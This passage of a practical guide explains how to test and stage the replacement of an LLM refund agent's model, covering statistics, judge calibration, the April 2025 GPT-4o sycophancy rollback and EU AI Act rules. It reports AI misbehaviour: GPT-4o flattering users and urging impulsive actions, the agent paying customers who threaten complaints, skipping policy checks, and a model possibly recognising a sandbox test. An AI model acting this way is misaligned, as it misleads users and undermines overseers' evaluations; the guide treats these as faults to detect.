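A characterization test records what a system does now. The programming site freeCodeCamp gives the example of a function that applies a 10% discount to amounts above 5,000. An order of exactly 5,000 gets no discount, which may be a mistake, but the test records that result anyway. If the business later decides that 5,000 should qualify, somebody changes the code and the test together, which makes the decision visible. Without the test, a programmer tidying the code could change the threshold without noticing.

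The expected results have to come from running the system. A language model asked to write the tests may fill in results that seem reasonable instead. In another of freeCodeCamp's examples, the code gives a discount only to customers older than 65, but the model fills in a discount for a customer aged exactly 65.

The tests should also cover side effects. A refund session pays money, sends an email and writes a memory note, so a test that checks only the decision would pass even if the new version stopped sending emails. A useful test runs a whole session in the sandbox and checks everything the agent tried to change. AgentEval's functional tests can do part of this for a team that can access the agent only through a chat window.

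Trying to preserve everything would make the agent impossible to change. freeCodeCamp suggests asking whether anyone outside the code would notice if a behaviour changed, and giving priority to things like money, permissions, retries and messages that other systems read. The owners mark each test accordingly (again invented):

| Current behaviour | What the test checks | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
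| The agent searches the policy before it refunds a customer without the VIP tag | A search comes before the payment in the trace | Preserve |
| Notes contain "Reason:" and one word | The exact text | Preserve while the accountant's script depends on it |
| The agent splits some large refunds | The total paid per order | Recorded only; the owners will repair it separately |
| The agent pays some customers who threaten to complain | The share of unjustified claims it pays | Recorded only; awaiting a decision |
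| The agent opens with "Happy to help!" | Nothing | Free to change |

If a test exposes a confirmed fault, freeCodeCamp recommends fixing it in a separate change. If the shop fixed split refunds and replaced the model on the same day, and refusals then rose, it wouldn't know which change caused the increase.

### Testing output that varies

The refund agent words its replies differently each time, so most tests have to check a reply's properties rather than its exact wording. The test for a refusal might require that the reply states the decision, names the rule behind it and promises no money. The "Reason:" note is an exception because a program reads it.

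One run of a test isn't enough to show whether a new version behaves differently. If the current agent pays a doubtful claim in 45% of runs, the new version could issue a single refund without any change in behavior. The owners therefore run each test repeatedly on both versions and compare the results.

tianpan.co proposes having a language model score the replies against a set of criteria and using the distribution of scores as the baseline. Keeping the distribution is good advice because an average can hide a serious change. If every old reply scores 4 out of 5, while three quarters of the new ones score 5 and the rest score 1, both versions average exactly 4.

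The scoring model, or judge, needs its own test, since it may be as lenient as the one that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. The owners should have people label a sample of replies without knowing which version wrote them, then measure two rates: how often the judge catches a bad reply (*s*) and how often it flags a good one (*f*). If it flags a share *r* of all replies, the true share of bad replies is about

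(*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the judge catches 90% of the replies that promise too much and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If it flags 9% of the old agent's replies, the true rate is about 4.7%. Now suppose the new model writes longer replies, and the judge wrongly flags 8% of the good ones. It would then flag about 12% of the new replies even if the true rate were still 4.7%. The owners therefore need labelled samples from both versions.

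### How many sessions a comparison needs

In the first 1,000 traces, the agent paid without a policy check in 60 sessions, or 6%. (That is the same 60 sessions as the 9% of refunds.) Suppose the owners would want to know if the new version did this in 9% of all sessions. The number of sessions they need from each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.06 and p₂ is 0.09. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is about 1,200 sessions per version, or roughly three days of the shop's full traffic. If only a tenth of customers get the new version, it takes about 29 days.

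The owners need fewer sessions from the new agent if they have a large record of the old one. With 12,300 old sessions, about 740 new ones are enough. But this compares October's customers with November's, so a difference may come from the season rather than the change to the agent. Running both versions at the same time avoids that problem.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the versions are alike. With 300 sessions per version, the owners would miss a rise from 6% to 9% about seven times in ten. A better method is to decide beforehand how much of a rise is acceptable and then check whether the confidence interval rules out a larger one. If each version skips the check in 6% of its 1,200 sessions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points, which rules out a rise of three points.

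The owners should also choose in advance a few measures to base their decision on. If they compare 20 independent properties at the 5% significance level and nothing has changed, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed.

### When there is too little traffic

A shop with 15 refund requests a day would need 80 days to collect 1,200 sessions from one version. It could settle for detecting only large changes, such as a rise from 6% to 15%, which takes about 180 sessions per version.

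Replaying the same recorded sessions through both versions requires fewer sessions, because most of the variation between customers cancels out and only the sessions where the versions differ count. If the new version skips the check wherever the old one did and in another 3% of sessions, about 260 replayed sessions are enough. If only the new version skips the check in 5% of sessions and only the old version skips it in 2%, the shop needs about 610.

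Running a few claims many times helps less than it seems to, since runs of the same claim tend to turn out alike. For *m* claims with *k* runs each, the equivalent number of independent sessions is

*mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same claim. With 60 claims, 20 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,200 runs are worth only about 114 independent sessions.

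At 15 requests a day, though, a person can read every session and approve every payment for the first few weeks, which is probably safer than relying on any of these calculations.

### Changing the agent in stages

The owners can start with replay, in which the new version handles recorded sessions in the sandbox. Replay shows how the new version decides when given the same information as the old one, without putting customers at risk. If the new version takes a different step, such as searching the policy for "damaged coat" when the old one searched for "returns", the recorded result no longer fits. The sandbox then needs a copy of the policy and database from the day of the session, or the comparison has to end there. Replay also can't show how customers would respond, and the new model may recognise the sandbox as a test.

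Next, the new version can run in a shadow deployment, where both versions process live requests but only the old version's actions take effect. This covers current products and customers that aren't in the recordings. But the customer responds to the old version, so after the first reply the new version is working from a conversation that contains the old version's replies instead of its own. The harness also has to intercept every change the new version tries to make, including any emails it tries to send, or customers will get emails from both versions.

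Only real use shows how customers react to the new version, so the owners then give it a small share of traffic. They should assign each customer, rather than each session, to one version, since otherwise one version's memory notes will influence the other's decisions. A small share of traffic often misses rare faults. With 5% of the shop's traffic, the new version handles 287 sessions in two weeks, and a fault that occurs once in 1,000 sessions has only a 25% chance of appearing. Slow effects, such as customers learning that threats work, may take months to appear.

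Throughout, the owners need a way to return to the old version. They decide in advance which results would trigger a return and who can order it, and they practise it once. If a problem disappears after the return, the change probably caused it. Returning doesn't recover money already paid, and the old agent will read whatever the new one wrote into memory. The owners also can't return once the supplier withdraws the old model.

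### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

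Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran several of the checks a careful team would use. The update generally did well on fixed test sets. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI chose the measurements over the testers' impressions and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

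Adding users to the A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test relied on signals such as ratings and preferences, which flattery can improve. The new training signal also came from users' ratings, so the training and the test were likely to err in the same direction. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. The refund agent's owners would repeat the mistake if they judged the new version by customer satisfaction, since an agent that pays unjustified claims will get high ratings.

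Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the measurements over its testers. That seems right for this release, but OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. A vague doubt is a good reason to pause and work out what to measure. OpenAI now goes further and says it will block a release over such doubts even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model first.

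OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then began a full rollback to the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

This was a retrained model in a chat product, so it is weak evidence of how often replacing an agent's model causes regressions. Abaev and colleagues provide closer evidence. In their experiment, a smaller model in the same harness failed ordinary requests far more often.

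### What EU law attaches to a change

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, except for certain regulated products and their safety components. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* lists the eight areas in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and essential services. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a high-risk system remains high-risk under the draft guidelines even if a person is involved.

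Handling refunds for an online shop probably isn't on the list, but a new use of the same model could be. For example, if the shop used the agent to rate its service staff, that use would fall under employment.

The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies or uses it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, lists three ways a company that only bought a system can take on a provider's duties: putting its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employee of the shop wrote the refund agent, so the shop is probably already its provider.

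A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements). It must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or change the purpose it was assessed for. The provider then needs a new assessment.

Whether replacing the model counts is unsettled. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) considers a recruiting tool whose vendor swaps in a newer model, and concludes that the answer depends largely on whether the original assessment anticipated such a swap. A provider that expects to change models can therefore save itself work by planning for the change in the first assessment. CERRE also says that revising system prompts, replacing safeguards or changing human oversight may alter a system's risks. CERRE is a research centre whose members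 include Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in the answer. The European Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question in June 2026.

A European Union regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. A system already in use on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a company has used a recruiting agent since before December 2027 and replaces its model in January 2028, the change might bring the agent under the Act.

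The staged change raises a legal question. The Act exempts testing before a system's release, but not testing in real-world conditions, and CERRE finds it unclear whether the exemption covers A/B tests with real users. The Act has a separate procedure for real-world tests of high-risk systems.

The original 2024 text of the AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes to the Act, so a team can check the current wording there. The refund agent's owners may want to keep part of the baseline for over a year because of the yearly tax summary, but data protection law limits how long they can keep customers' details.

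Since 2 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*, providers have had to design chatbots and similar systems so that users know they are dealing with AI. This duty applies even to systems that aren't high-risk, so the shop should test that the new version still tells users.

### When to stop investigating

An investigation of an agent can go on indefinitely. Palanisamy and Thiagarajan describe modernisation projects that stall in analysis and never change anything. The agent's owners can stop once they have tests for every important behaviour that the planned change could affect and answering the remaining questions wouldn't change their decision. For example, if they are going to keep a clause in the prompt that forbids thanking a customer twice, they don't need to know why it is there.

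They can also estimate the probability that the next session will take a path they haven't seen. It is about the number of paths seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions, according to a formula by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If seven paths occur once each in 1,000 sessions, the probability is about 0.7%, which would be about three sessions a day at the shop. The owners can accept this if the payment check limits what an unfamiliar path could cost. The estimate applies only to sessions like those already recorded, so it doesn't include the January summary.

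If the agent is doing harm now, the owners act before finishing the investigation. They save a copy of its prompt, settings and memory, then make the smallest reversible change that reliably stops the harm. Usually that means removing the permission that lets the agent do the harm. But if a shop's agent is refusing valid claims, blocking payments doesn't help those customers, and the shop would have to send the claims to staff.

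The owners also need to act quickly when a supplier sets a date for withdrawing the model, but they should record what the agent does rather than try to repair it. They should run as many sandbox claims as they can on the old model before then and leave the analysis for later.

### Replacing the refund agent's model

The rest of the example is invented too. The owners show the head of customer service the 60 refunds without a policy check. She recognises the pattern because two years ago she promised a group of regular customers that the shop would pay their claims of up to 100 euros without questions. She finds the email with the list of customers, and all 212 VIP tags date from the afternoon it was sent.

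Of the 60 refunds, 53 were within her limit and seven were not. She confirms the exemption for the 53 and says the other seven were faults. Nobody had written the exemption into the prompt, so the old model had apparently come close to it by treating "VIP" as a reason for leniency. A new model might interpret the tag differently, so the owners add the exemption and its limit to the prompt.

She also says the exemption was never meant to affect the 200-euro cap. In the sandbox, the owners send VIP claims for 200 euros, 200.01 euros and 500 euros to the payment check, with and without an approval code. The check accepts the 200-euro payments and stops both larger ones when the code is missing. The owners then fix the split refunds separately by making the payment system add up all refunds for an order. After each change, they rerun the tests on the old model so the baseline describes the agent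 they are about to replace.

The owners then replay 1,206 sessions through both models. The old model issues a refund without checking the policy in 73 sessions and the new one in 110, and 38 of those 110 involve customers without the VIP tag. The owners stop relying on the prompt to enforce the check and change the harness to block a refund unless the agent has searched the policy or the exemption applies. Another test fails because the new model writes "Grounds:" in its notes, so the harness now adds the word "Reason:" itself.

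The new model pays 4 of the 20 unjustified claims from customers who threaten to complain, compared with 9 for the old one. Chance could easily explain that difference, so the owners record it without calling it an improvement.

The two versions run in parallel for a week and disagree in 140 of 2,870 sessions. Service staff review those 140 without knowing which version made which decision. They prefer the new version's decision in 80 cases and the old one's in 45, and reject both in 15.

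The new version then goes to 5% of customers. None of the measures gets worse, but two members of staff say that its refusals sound cold. The owners keep the share at 5% and read all the refusals. Many don't say which rule the decision is based on, and the tests had checked for this only in a few easy cases. The owners add harder cases, correct the prompt and repeat the replay before giving the new version to a quarter of customers and then to all of them. They keep the old version available until the end of January, and the tax adviser checks the yearly summary by hand.
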